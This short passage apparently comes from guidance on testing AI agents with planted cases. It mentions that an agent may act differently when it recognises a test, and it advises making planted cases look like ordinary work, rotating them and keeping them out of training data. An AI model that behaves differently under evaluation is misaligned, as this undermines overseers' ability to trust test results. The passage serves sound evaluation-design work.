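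An agent may also behave differently if it recognizes a planted case as a test, which OpenAI lists among the limits of its own evaluations. Planted cases should therefore look like ordinary work and arrive through the same channels. The evaluator should replace them regularly, keep them out of the agent's training data, and repeat the test after each recalibration.
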